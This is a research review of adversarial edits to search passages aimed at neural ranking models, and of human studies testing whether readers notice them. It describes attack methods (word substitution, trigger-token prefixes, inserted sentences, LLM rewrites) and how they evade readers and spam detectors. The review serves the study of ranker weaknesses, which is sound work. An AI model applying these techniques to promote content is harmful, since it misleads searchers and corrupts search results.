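# Do people notice adversarially edited search passages? How imperceptibility, fluency, meaning and legitimacy are tested

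## How search rankings work and how passages are edited to climb them

Search systems increasingly order their results with neural ranking models, which are trained language models that score how well a passage answers a query. An adversarially edited passage is one whose wording somebody has changed to raise that score. Since 2022 computer scientists have published methods for making such edits, usually claiming that people will not notice them. Their stated aim is mostly to find weaknesses in ranking models before search companies come to depend on the models. Whether people notice an edit depends a good deal on what it looks like on the page, which depends on how the ranking works.

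### Retrieval and re-ranking

A text search commonly runs in two stages. The collection may hold millions of passages, too many for a slow model to score one by one, so a fast method first selects candidates. In the research described here, that method is usually BM25, which scores each passage by the query words it contains and passes on the top hundred or thousand. A slower neural ranking model then reorders these candidates. In the most common design, the model takes the query and one passage together as input and returns a single score, which the system uses to sort the candidates.

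The second stage improves rankings enough to justify the extra computation. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) compared the two stages on a standard set of web queries, using the average of 1/rank for the first relevant passage in the top ten. On a scale of 0 to 100, BM25 alone scored 18.4 and the neural ranking model scored 39.5.

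But such a model can also give a high score to a passage that no person would choose. It learns from examples, in which it has to score a relevant passage above an irrelevant one, and nothing in this training obliges it to use the grounds a person would use. Any feature of the text that went along with relevance in the examples will do, and an editor can sometimes supply the feature without supplying an answer. Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, added a few words to passages that BERT, a widely used language model, had ranked below 50th in lists of 100. Three well-chosen words at the start of the passage were enough, on average, to bring it into the top three. The model leaned heavily on the opening of a text, and some of the same words worked for many unrelated queries. (These researchers had full access to the model's internals, which an outsider would not have.)

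*Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of how far a model's score can differ from a person's judgement. The query is "what type of eruption does pavolf have", apparently a misspelling of the Alaskan volcano Pavlof. One candidate passage is about the cost of the French and Indian War and uses "eruption" only as a figure of speech. The model ranked it 998th. Adding "is known as torvolf" to the front raised it to 65th, and adding the less grammatical "type known as torvolf" instead raised it to 6th. There is no such thing as a torvolf, and the edited passage still contains nothing about volcanoes.

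### The attacker's aim

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, put the aim into a formula that later papers have largely kept. Let q be the query, d the target passage (the one the attacker wants to promote) and d′ its edited version. The attacker looks for a d′ such that

Rank(q, d′) < Rank(q, d), with Sim(d, d′) ≥ ε.

Rank 1 is the top of the list, so a smaller number is better. Sim is a computed similarity in meaning between the two versions, and ε is a minimum that the researcher sets. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) states the same two conditions. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) makes the first condition stricter by requiring the edited passage to reach the top k results, with k set at 10.

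The similarity condition exists because the attacker wants readers to see a particular message, such as an advertisement or a false claim. Rewriting an advertisement into a good answer might raise the passage's rank, but it would also remove the message.

These papers also require that people find the edited passage acceptable, but they state this condition only in words, not in the formula. Wu and colleagues ask that it be "imperceptible to human judges". *EMPRA* gives a practical reason, which is that nonsensical or irrelevant phrases make readers distrust the passage and so defeat the attack. A program can check rank and similarity while it is producing the edit, but readers' reactions have to be estimated from automatic scores or tested afterwards on people.

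Most of the work assumes a black-box setting, in which the attacker can send queries and see the order of the results, but not the scores or the workings of the model. Many methods therefore train a stand-in model on the rankings they observe and design the edit against it, so their success depends on how well the stand-in matches the real model. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024) defines a ranking attack as editing a document that is already among the candidates. Chen and colleagues concede that the edit has an effect only if the first stage still retrieves the passage.

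### Four kinds of edit

Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) sort the methods by the size of the unit that changes, from single words to whole documents, and a reader would sort them in much the same way. In an invented example, the query is "when to prune apple trees" and the target passage is a small advertisement: "Our orchard shop sells cider, honey and garden tools. We are open all year."

The lightest edit replaces individual words. The sentences and their order stay the same, except that an occasional word fits slightly less well, as in "Our orchard store sells cider, honey and gardening implements. We are open all season." PRADA, a method by Wu and colleagues, replaces the words that matter most to the ranking with near-synonyms, keeping a replacement only if it raises the passage's rank. On short passages it changed 7.8% of the words, or four or five in a passage of average length.

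A second kind of edit adds a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words), normally at the start of the passage, as in "apple pruned tree when known Our orchard shop sells cider, honey and garden tools. We are open all year." One such method, from Wang and colleagues, which later papers call Brittle-BERT, chooses the tokens purely for their effect on the score. Wang and colleagues accept that the result reads unnaturally, since they were as interested in which words kept recurring as in the attack. Another method, PAT, from Liu and colleagues, also requires the string to resemble ordinary language and to connect plausibly with the passage. These requirements are not especially strict, since PAT produced "is known as torvolf" with both in force.

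Other methods leave every original word in place and insert a whole sentence: "Our orchard shop sells cider, honey and garden tools. Many owners of apple trees prune them in late winter. We are open all year." The grammar is correct throughout, so the reader can only notice that one sentence is off the subject. IDEM, from Chen and colleagues, has a language model write up to 500 sentences of at most twelve words that link the query to the passage, and keeps the one that best balances fit and relevance. It can place the sentence anywhere, though with a good stand-in model more than four fifths of the sentences ended up at the beginning. EMPRA derives its addition from the passage's own sentences, which it shifts towards text that suits the query, so the addition keeps something of the original. CRAFT, from *Led to Mislead*, trains a large language model on earlier insertions that had worked.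 It excludes any sentence that contains or answers the query, which would rule out the sample sentence about late winter.

The heaviest kind of edit rewrites the passage: "Late winter is the time to prune apple trees, and our orchard shop has the tools for it, along with cider and honey, all year round." One example is AttChain, the method of *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024). According to Bigdeli and colleagues, it works in five steps. At each step, a large language model proposes changes, using higher-ranked passages as a guide, and the ranking model scores them. The successful changes carry over into the next step. Because the finished text combines several rounds of editing, it may have no visible break between old and new. Bigdeli and colleagues object that so much rewriting can change the message the attacker wanted to spread. They are promoting a rival method, but the objection is fair.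 It applies least to methods that only insert text.

The papers also use a crude edit, which they call Query+, as a control. It puts the text of the query in front of the passage and changes nothing else: "when to prune apple trees Our orchard shop sells cider, honey and garden tools. We are open all year." Liu and colleagues class it with keyword stuffing. It takes no skill and no stand-in model, and it moves passages a long way up, but an attentive reader should notice it. A subtler method is worth the extra effort only if it improves on Query+.

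### Target passages and measures of strength

Nearly all of these experiments use MS MARCO, a public collection that Microsoft built from real queries to its search engine Bing. It contains about 8.8 million passages from web pages, averaging 58 words each, and 6,980 development queries that researchers commonly use for testing. Wu and colleagues also used its companion collection of whole web documents, which average 1,129 words. Length matters because readers can more easily overlook a handful of odd words in a long page than in a short paragraph.

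For each query, researchers must choose which passages to promote. The usual scheme now, which Chen and colleagues applied to 1,000 queries, takes ten passages from the neural ranking model's ordering of a thousand candidates. Five, called Easy-5, come from ranks 51 to 100, one from each block of ten ranks. The other five, called Hard-5, are the lowest-ranked passages, at ranks 996 to 1,000. Like the war passage at rank 998, these tend to be texts that made the list because they share a word or two with the query. To raise such a passage, an editor usually has to add material unrelated to its original content, which seems likely to give readers more to notice. For tests that are impractical to run on thousands of passages, such as human judgement, Bigdeli and colleagues (2024) used 32 passages drawn from both groups.

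In the earlier papers, Wu and colleagues took nine targets per query from ranks 11 to 100, and Liu and colleagues took only the five at the bottom. The same strength figure can therefore reflect a harder task in one paper than in another.

Researchers report strength in three numbers:

- The success rate is the share of target passages that rank higher after the edit than before, by however little.
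- The top-10 share is the share of target passages that move from outside the top ten into it.
- The average gain is the mean of Rank(q, d) − Rank(q, d′), the number of places won.

Suppose three passages start at ranks 60, 75 and 90 and finish at 8, 40 and 95. Two rose, so the success rate is 67%. One entered the top ten, so the top-ten rate is 33%. The average gain is (52 + 35 − 5) / 3, or about 27 places.

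The three measures can give very different results for the same edit. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the control, which put the query in front of the passage, had a success rate of 100% in both groups. The top-10 share was 86.9% for passages from ranks 51–100 and 47.8% for the lowest five, but the average gain was 70.3 places in the first group and 955.1 in the second. The second group gained more places because it started lower. A passage at rank 998 has 997 places to climb, while one at rank 75 has 74. The success rate hardly separates one strong method from another. The top-10 share is the most informative measure, since searchers seldom look much further, and "attack strength" usually refers to it.

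### From keyword repetition to reader tests

People were manipulating search results long before neural ranking models. Wu and colleagues adopt a definition of web spam that covers any change to web pages meant to make a search engine rank them higher than they deserve. Spammers built networks of links, repeated likely query words in the text, or stitched together sentences from pages that already ranked well. Wu and colleagues present their word replacement method as a new kind of web spam, and they tested it against older techniques.

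Repeating query words also works on a neural ranking model. Overwriting part of a passage with them raised the rank of 99.5% of the targets, against 91.4% for PRADA. Liu and colleagues similarly found that the query-prepending control outperformed PAT in most of their ranking tests. But repetition is easier to detect. When Wu and colleagues ran a spam detector on the longer documents at its most lenient setting, it flagged 81.0% of those with repeated query words and 7.1% of those edited by PRADA. If crude edits raise rankings as much as subtle ones or more, the case for subtle edits depends almost entirely on their going unnoticed.

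The field took its standard for imperceptibility from image recognition. In a well-known demonstration, researchers added faint noise to a picture of a panda. People still saw a panda, but the program labelled it a gibbon. With images, researchers can limit the change to each pixel so that the eye doesn't notice it. With text, readers can see every replaced word. Limiting the size of an edit therefore doesn't settle whether readers will take it for ordinary writing. Wang and colleagues nonetheless relied on such a limit, keeping the number of added tokens small. Wu and colleagues mixed edited documents with untouched ones and asked three people to say which had been attacked.

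## What it means for an edit to go unnoticed

An edit can go unnoticed in several senses, and papers on search attacks tend to use the single word "imperceptible" for all of them. Researchers who study attacks on text classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews) have drawn finer distinctions. Four notions cover most of the ground:

- An edit is imperceptible if a reader who compares the two versions sees no difference.
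- An edited text is unsuspicious if a reader who has not seen the original finds nothing odd in it.
- It is natural if it seems to be the work of a person.
- It is valid if readers still perceive the property that matters in it. In a film review this might be the reviewer's favourable opinion, and in an advertisement the offer.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) propose that, in some settings, an attack on text should have to produce results that don't arouse suspicion. As an example of an edit that fails this test, they change Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" The edit preserves the meaning and grammar, but anyone who knows the poem's age will suspect that somebody has changed it. They add that suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks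 normal in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

The terms "natural" and "valid" come from *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), which treats suspicion as the main sign that a text is unnatural. For search, it helps to separate suspicion from unnaturalness, because people tamper with texts too. A passage can read as if a person wrote it and still look as if that person added something for a search engine.

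### Why side-by-side comparison rarely suits text

Researchers can add faint noise to a picture, but text has no ordinary equivalent. A reader who can see both versions of a text can find even a single replaced character. Morris and colleagues write that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable.

Applied strictly, then, the standard from image research would fail every method described so far, including the replacement of four or five words by near-synonyms. It would also test a situation that searchers are never in, because a person reading a page of results sees only the edited version. Researchers can more usefully ask whether that version arouses suspicion by itself. (Some dispute that even this matters, for instance when an attacker only has to get past an automatic filter.)

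One kind of text edit meets the strict standard. Computers store each character as a numeric code, and different codes can produce the same shape on the screen. The Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart look identical in most typefaces, and some codes display nothing. A passage edited only by swapping or adding such codes looks the same as the original even when the two are side by side, so it passes all four tests. A program that compares the codes still finds the change immediately.

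A smooth rewrite by a language model has almost the opposite properties. The rewritten orchard advertisement opens with advice on pruning and shares hardly a phrase with the original, so anyone who compared the two would notice the difference. On its own, it reads like ordinary advertising copy. Its weak point is validity, because the shop mainly wanted to sell cider and honey and now has a text about pruning.

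The notions also differ when an editor inserts a fluent sentence that does not belong, such as the one about pruning in late winter between the orchard shop's list of goods and its opening times. A reader may well say that a person wrote the result, and may also say that somebody has tampered with it. The second judgment depends on whether the reader attributes the stray sentence to, say, a shopkeeper who rambles or someone trying to attract search traffic.

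Readers may also suspect text that nobody has edited. If a beekeeper writing in a second language says "We are selling since thirty years the honeys of our mountain", readers may take the odd phrasing for the work of a program. Morris and colleagues showed ten judges a genuine film review that begins "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue", and five of them thought that a computer had altered it. The share of edited texts that readers suspect therefore means little unless we also know how often the same readers suspect unedited ones.

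### Whether "seems human-written" still separates anything

Readers cannot safely conclude that no program has interfered with a text because it seems human-written. That conclusion is sound only if readers can recognise machine-written text and honest authors do not publish it, and honest authors now do. A shop owner who drafts an ordinary product page with a language model has manipulated nothing, and a reader who correctly identified the page as machine-written would still not know whether anybody had edited it to raise its ranking.

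Readers mostly cannot identify machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper about suspicions of machine authorship in Amazon book reviews, summarises earlier experiments. In six of them, with 4,600 participants, people recognised machine-written self-descriptions 50–52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Training raised accuracy to only about 55% on text from GPT-3, an early large language model. With poetry, readers did slightly worse than chance, at 46.6%.

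Newer work has found much the same. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, whose ratings of human and machine text did not differ significantly. Participants also rated text from small, freely available models no differently from text by GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified the origin of 58.6% of machine-written texts with false content but only 44.6% of those with truthful content, so a truthful machine-written text was more likely than not to pass as human.

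There are exceptions. In the same survey of earlier experiments in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, people who use language models daily for their own writing identified machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the phrases that gave it away. Being alert to the possibility can also help a great deal. In a study of conversations covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), accuracy was 85% among people who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% among those who did not. Searchers, like the second group, usually have no warning.

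Many texts now have both a human and a machine author, so whether a person wrote them no longer has a clear answer. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) showed judges 1,999 pairs of texts by people writing with AI assistance and asked which text in each pair was the human one. One writer in each pair had seen a warning about AI detection and the other had not. The judges chose the warned writer's text 54.13% of the time. The difference is small but more than chance would explain, and it probably reflects how carefully people had revised their drafts.

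Whether a search passage seems human-written is therefore a poor test. Readers are much better at telling whether a program has altered human-written text, at least when the alteration has damaged the wording. The large reader studies have mostly examined this kind of damage.

### A survey of nine attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 adults. They recruited about half through LinkedIn and university networks and the rest through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey used more than 3,000 English film and service reviews of at most 50 words. Nine published attacks had replaced words in some of them until a classifier labelled a favourable review unfavourable, or the reverse.

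The researchers measured five things:

- validity, the share of altered texts in which readers saw the same opinion, favourable or unfavourable, as in the original
- suspiciousness, the share that readers called "computer-altered" instead of "written by a human"
- detectability, the share of the changed words that readers could point out
- grammaticality, whether readers saw grammatical errors
- meaningfulness, how clear the text was and how well it kept the original meaning, each on a scale from 1 to 4

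The questionnaire had three parts. Participants first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time, with no text appearing in more than one version. For each, they said what the reviewer's opinion was, judged the grammar and clarity, and decided whether a computer had altered the text. If they thought so, they marked the words they suspected. They then saw four more altered texts, were told how many words had been changed, and had to pick them out. They saw these four texts next to the originals only in the last part, where they judged whether the changes had introduced errors or lost meaning.

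Participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Everyone saw equal numbers of both, so about 69% of their answers were correct. Morris and colleagues found almost the same rate, 69.2%, with ten judges and a single attack. Participants found 45.3% of the changed words in the texts they suspected, and 52.4% when they knew how many to look for. They identified the reviewer's opinion correctly in 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals.

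The attacks differed widely, and an attack that did well on one measure often did badly on another. In the table, "words found" refers to the task in which readers knew the number of changes.

| Attack | Opinion recognised (%) | Called computer-altered (%) | Words found (%) | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 45.3 | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 44.3 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
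| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 39.4 | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 63.7 | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| Original texts | 88.8 | 21.4 | – | 3.44 | – |

BAE and CLARE aroused less suspicion than most of the other attacks, but readers of their texts recognised the reviewer's opinion only slightly more often than chance. Both attacks use a language model to propose words that fit the surrounding sentence. This may well explain the result, since "a dull performance" fits a sentence as well as "a brilliant performance" does. Texts from the Kuleshov attack, by contrast, conveyed the opinion almost as well as the originals, but nearly two thirds of them looked altered. Avoiding suspicion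 and preserving the opinion are therefore different properties, and a paper that reports only one gives an incomplete account of an attack.

FGA looks best overall, but it had an advantage. Suspicion rose with the share of words changed, and FGA changes at most a fifth of them, whereas the survey included texts from most of the other attacks with up to two fifths changed. (IGA has the same limit as FGA and still aroused suspicion in 59.1% of cases, so the limit does not explain everything.)

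Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear and 25.5% of those they found very clear, which is not much above the rate for originals. Native English speakers caught fewer of the altered texts (57.0%) than people with a professional command of English (64.6%).

Dyrmishi and colleagues seem to have read their answers about grammar the wrong way round. They report, with some surprise, that readers saw errors more often in texts they took for human than in texts they took for altered, and conclude that grammar has little to do with seeming natural. But they had asked readers whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it was correct. Readers suspected that 44.6% of the texts with the answer "yes" had been altered, and 73.0% of those with the answer "no". If these are the answers to the question as worded, people are more suspicious of bad grammar,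 as one would expect. The same mistake would explain another result that puzzled the researchers, that readers apparently reported fewer errors as more words changed while an automatic grammar checker found more.

### Degrees of suspicion

A choice between "human" and "computer-altered" doesn't show how sure a reader is. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) therefore used a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They collected 3,715 judgements of about 3,000 sentences from film reviews through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Four fifths of the sentences had been altered by one of four attacks. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues introduces misspellings, and the other three replace words. The judges knew that people had written all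 the sentences and that an algorithm had altered some of them to fool another computer system.

Original sentences scored 2.05 on average and altered ones 2.42, so both averages were on the human side of the scale. The table lists the scores for each attack alongside the results of the 2023 survey, which included a faster version of the Alzantot attack under the name FGA.

| Text | Mean suspicion (1–5) | Rated 4 or 5 (%) | Called computer-altered in the 2023 survey (%) |
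|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17 | 21.4 |
| Alzantot | 2.23 | 21 | 46.5 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21 | 61.5 |
| Pruthi (misspellings) | 2.55 | 30 | – |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35 | 50.6 |

If a score of 4 or 5 counts as suspicion, the judges in Tonni and colleagues' study suspected 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the originals. In the earlier survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the figures were 60.3% and 21.4%. Tonni and colleagues also count every score above 1 as suspicion, which gives 71% for the altered sentences, and they note that this is closer to the earlier survey's 60.3%. But the same rule gives 61% for the originals. By either rule, the gap between altered and original sentences is about ten percentage points, compared with 39 in the earlier survey.

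TextFooler aroused more suspicion than BAE in the 2023 study but clearly less in the 2025 study. Tonni and colleagues say they do not know why. The studies differed in several ways that could matter, including how much text was changed and what readers knew in advance. The 2023 participants had read that a program replaced some words with others. A suspicion score evidently depends on the test as well as the attack.

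A smaller follow-up of 750 judgements showed more clearly how much readers' expectations matter. Tonni and colleagues told the judges, truthfully, that most of the sentences were altered. Every score went up, but the order of the attacks did not change. Original sentences now averaged 2.42, the same score that altered sentences had received without the warning.

Individual judges disagreed a good deal. Three paid judges rated each of 315 sentences, and the researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from the middle one. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 5 lie 1, 0 and 3 points from the middle score of 2, which gives 4/3, or 1.33, the largest value possible. The average over all the sentences was 0.61, a little under half the maximum, and all three judges agreed on only 43 sentences. They disagreed least about the originals and most about BAE's sentences. Three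 colleagues of the researchers, native speakers who did not know the purpose of the study, disagreed with one another slightly more than the paid judges did.

Suspicion was also almost unrelated to how closely the altered sentence matched the original. Tonni and colleagues compared the suspicion scores with eleven automatic measures of similarity, and the strongest correlation was −0.14, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. This is a problem for research on search attacks, where the only condition the formula places on the text is usually a minimum similarity. An edited passage can be well above that minimum and still look strange.

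Tonni and colleagues trained a program to predict the judges' suspicion scores, and its predictions correlated with the real ones at about 0.5. They then had TextFooler reject any wording with a high predicted score. In 18 of 23 pairs, most judges found the new version more human than the first. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked sentences whose first version the predictor rated as especially suspicious, which left plenty of room for improvement. But if attackers can estimate suspicion, they can choose wording that arouses less of it, so how suspicious older attacks look may not be a good guide to newer ones.

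### Changed names, inflections and foreign words

The same researchers noticed three recurring kinds of change while reading the most suspicious sentences, and studied them in Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, a paper for the Australasian Language Technology Association (ALTA) workshop. Some edits changed names, so that a customer who had imported cables "from the us and china" now imported yarn "from the us and porcelain". Others used the wrong form of a word, such as "technician" for "technical". A few brought in foreign words, such as "lois", French for "laws", in place of "bill".

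Judges in the study saw the original and altered texts together, with the changed words in colour, and rated how close the two were from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different), so the ratings do not measure suspicion. The main set was 1,800 customer reviews from Trustpilot, all altered by TextFooler. The average rating was 2.82. It was 3.12 for the 100 texts with changed names, 2.84 for the 598 with unsuitable word forms and 2.78 for the 22 with foreign words.

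Only the changed names had a statistically significant effect, adding about 0.3 points when the researchers accounted for the other two changes. Too few texts contained foreign words to rule out an effect from them. All three changes together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings of how far an altered text seemed from its original.

The researchers then took the 449 texts that judges had rated 4 or 5, had TextFooler alter the originals again without these three sorts of change, and collected new ratings. The rating improved for 247 of them. Some of the 449 would probably have been rated better the second time even with the same wording, because they were selected for their bad ratings and single ratings vary a good deal from one judge to the next. Without fresh ratings of the old versions, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the new rules.

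The paper's appendix has the most useful result on the difference between imperceptible and unsuspicious edits. It covers 603 altered film reviews that were rated for both suspicion and closeness to the original. Judges who saw only the altered version gave 69.5% of the reviews a suspicion score of 1 or 2. Judges who saw both versions rated only 42.0% as close to the original (also a score of 1 or 2). The two ratings had a correlation of 0.58, but many reviews that looked clearly different beside the original aroused little suspicion without it.

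### From film reviews to search results

Search attacks that replace words, such as PRADA, come closest to what these readers saw, but even for them the figures do not transfer directly. PRADA changed 7.8% of the words in short passages, while most of the texts in the 2023 survey had a far larger share changed. Going by Dyrmishi and colleagues' counts, only about one in seven judgements on altered texts shown alone concerned a text with at most 10% of its words changed, and more than a quarter concerned a text with 35% to 40% changed. Suspicion rose with the share of words changed, so 60.3% is probably too high an estimate for edits as light as PRADA's.

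The studies offer much less evidence about inserted sentences and whole rewrites. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that readers may react differently to insertions. Their participants were looking for wrong words, but a well-made insertion contains none. The oddity is in the transition between sentences, which a reader can easily miss in a short review and may or may not notice in a search result.

These readers also had no query in mind. Someone who wants to know when to prune apple trees may welcome the stray sentence in the orchard shop's advertisement as the only useful one on the page, or may find that the text about cider and honey around it looks out of place. A list of results also gives the reader other passages to compare, and perhaps less time for each. The studies of reviews cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

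A test on search passages also needs to include untouched texts. Readers suspected 21.4% of genuine reviews in one study and between 17% and 61% in the other, depending on the threshold the researchers used, and web passages can be much clumsier than film reviews. Validity is the hardest notion to apply to search passages, because they have no label like "favourable" that an edit should preserve. An edit might instead have to preserve the message the attacker wants to spread, or the passage's usefulness as an answer to the query. In the orchard shop's advertisement, the pruning sentence makes the passage more useful as an answer but slightly weakens the advertising.

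## Tests in which people judged edited search passages

Four papers on search attacks, PRADA, PAT, IDEM and EMPRA, test whether people notice the edits. In all four tests, annotators read a mixture of passages and mark each one 1 if it looks normal or 0 if it looks manipulated. The imperceptibility score is the average of these marks, so a score of 0.85 means that 85% of the judgements were "normal". If the passages were unedited, the other 15% were false alarms.

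The human tests are much smaller than the automatic experiments in the same papers. Bigdeli and colleagues used each method to edit 10,000 passages, but annotators were scarce and judged only 32 per method. Wu and colleagues criticize one earlier study for relying on human judges to check text quality, and they propose automatic measures as a more convenient way to compare methods. *Led to Mislead*, the 2026 paper on CRAFT, reports only automatic measures in its sections on text quality.

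### Measuring agreement between annotators

An average can hide a good deal of disagreement. If two annotators each call half the passages manipulated, they may have picked the same half or opposite halves. All four papers therefore report kappa, which measures agreement between annotators after allowing for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases in which the annotators gave the same answer. Pₑ is the share expected to match if each annotator had answered "normal" and "manipulated" in the same overall proportions but at random. The score is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

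Suppose two annotators judge 32 passages and agree on 24 of them, so Pₒ is 0.75. If each calls half the passages normal, random answers would match half the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), and kappa is 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5. If each calls three quarters of them normal, random answers would match more often (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625), and kappa falls to 0.125 / 0.375, or 0.33. Kappa is lower in the second case, even though the annotators agree on just as many passages, because two people who mostly answer "normal" will often agree by chance.

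Wu and colleagues had three annotators, so they used Fleiss' kappa, which averages the agreement over every pair of annotators. Like Chen and colleagues, they follow the common convention of calling values above 0.4 "moderate agreement". Kappa measures only how consistent annotators are with each other, so annotators who all wrongly suspect the same unedited passages will still have a high kappa.

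### Replaced words in long documents

The largest of the four tests also had the most favourable result. Wu and colleagues took 40 queries from the collection of whole web documents and nine target documents for each query, 360 in all. Each document appeared in three versions: the original, one in which PRADA had replaced some words, and one in which a stretch of the text had been overwritten with repeated query words. Three labellers received all 1,080 texts in shuffled order and judged whether each had been attacked. Wu and colleagues do not say who the labellers were or what they knew about such attacks.

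The originals scored 0.88, the PRADA versions 0.85 and the versions with repeated keywords 0.06. The labellers therefore suspected editing in 12% of their judgements on untouched documents and 15% of those on PRADA's versions. They also rated the grammar of each text from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 3.50, PRADA's versions 3.23 and the versions with repeated keywords 1.69.

The labellers were fairly consistent, with a kappa of about 0.48 for the originals, 0.49 for PRADA and 0.65 for repeated keywords. Together with the scores, these values imply that any two labellers gave the same answer for about 87% of the PRADA documents and 96% of those with repeated keywords.

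An example from the paper suggests one reason PRADA did so well. The query is "government does do", and the document is a page from a question-and-answer site about the government of Japan. In the version with repeated keywords, the three query words repeat for several lines without a break. PRADA's version contains slips such as "what kind of government did japan has". Such a slip might well attract attention by itself, but a third of the texts in the test contained long runs of repeated words, which may have shaped the labellers' idea of what an attack looks like. The original page is also untidy, with the site's slogans mixed into the answer, so a wrong verb form does not stand out much.

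The labellers may have known the documents quite well by the end, since each appeared three times. They also rated how well the edited versions kept their meaning, which required comparing them with the originals. If they did this before or during the other task, they could have recognised replaced words from memory. That would make PRADA's score of 0.85 more impressive, but the contrast with the repeated keywords makes it less impressive. Wu and colleagues did not test either effect.

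### Words added at the front of a passage

To test PAT, Liu and colleagues recruited three doctoral students in information science. Each had more than three years' experience annotating text and had received professional training. They judged 50 samples for each version of the attack. In these samples, the attack had added six words to passages from the very bottom of the ranking.

The students rated the fluency of the added words alone from 1 to 5, and judged whether the added words and the passage together looked normal.

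| Text added at the front | Fluency of the addition (1–5) | Imperceptibility score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query itself (control) | 4.78 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| PAT | 4.35 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| PAT without the fluency requirement | 3.18 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| PAT without the requirement to fit the passage | 3.62 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| PAT without either requirement | 2.68 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

The query-prepending control had the most fluent additions but the lowest imperceptibility score. Each addition was a query that someone had typed into a search engine, so it read like ordinary language. The queries stood out because they were unrelated to the text that followed, as when a question about a volcano comes before a passage on the French and Indian War. A fluency rating for the added words alone could not have revealed this problem.

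The weakened versions of PAT point the same way. When Liu and colleagues dropped the requirement that the string should fit the passage, its fluency fell moderately, from 4.35 to 3.62, but the imperceptibility score collapsed from 0.70 to 0.14. Dropping only the fluency requirement had the same effect on the score. It seems that neither requirement achieves much without the other. (The two weakened versions also have the same kappa and the same value for agreement on fluency, so a slip in the published table is possible.)

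The score of 0.70 is hard to interpret because the students saw no unedited passages. Three in ten judgements on PAT's passages were "perceptible", but some of these may have reflected suspicion that the students would have had of any passage from the web. The students had also rated the added words separately, so unlike searchers, they may well have known where the addition stopped and the original began.

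### Inserted sentences

Chen and colleagues tested IDEM, which inserts a whole sentence, against four other edits. They selected 32 passages with each type of edit and 32 unedited ones, mixed them, and divided them into two groups. Two annotators judged each group, which gave 64 judgements per type of passage. All the annotators were computer science graduate students who knew enough to understand how a ranking attack works.

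IDEM appeared in two settings, choosing its sentence from up to 100 candidates in one and up to 500 in the other. A larger pool allows a stronger attack, but it may also lead the method to choose sentences that match the query more conspicuously. Annotators answered "normal" in 50 of 64 judgements for the smaller pool (a score of 0.78), 44 of 64 for the unedited passages (0.69) and 41 of 64 for the larger pool (0.64). The six-judgement difference between the smaller pool and the unedited passages is too small to show that people find the edited passages more natural.

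The annotators barely agreed about the passages in the better setting, where kappa was only 0.11. Chen and colleagues find this reasonable, since people can hardly agree about edits they cannot see. Random answers would also produce a low kappa, but the same annotators reached values between 0.43 and 0.69 on every other type of passage, so they were unlikely to have been careless.

A score and its kappa are enough to calculate the underlying counts, assuming the usual formula for two annotators. For IDEM's better setting, the annotators agreed on 22 of the 32 passages, and only 2 looked manipulated to both. For PAT, 12 passages looked manipulated to both. Six of the unedited passages also looked manipulated to both, so some genuine web text is apparently odd enough to make two informed readers independently suspect an attack.

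The paper's examples show what kind of sentence can pass as normal. The query is about when a baby is old enough to ride in a back carrier, and the target passage advises parents to carry their babies in a sling. With the smaller pool, IDEM inserted "A child of any age can wear shoes with a sling." With the larger pool, it inserted "Most parents wear infant carriers around age 3, 4, and 5." Both sentences are grammatical but make little sense. If annotators called passages like these normal, they presumably blamed the nonsense on a careless writer.

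### Rewrites by a large language model

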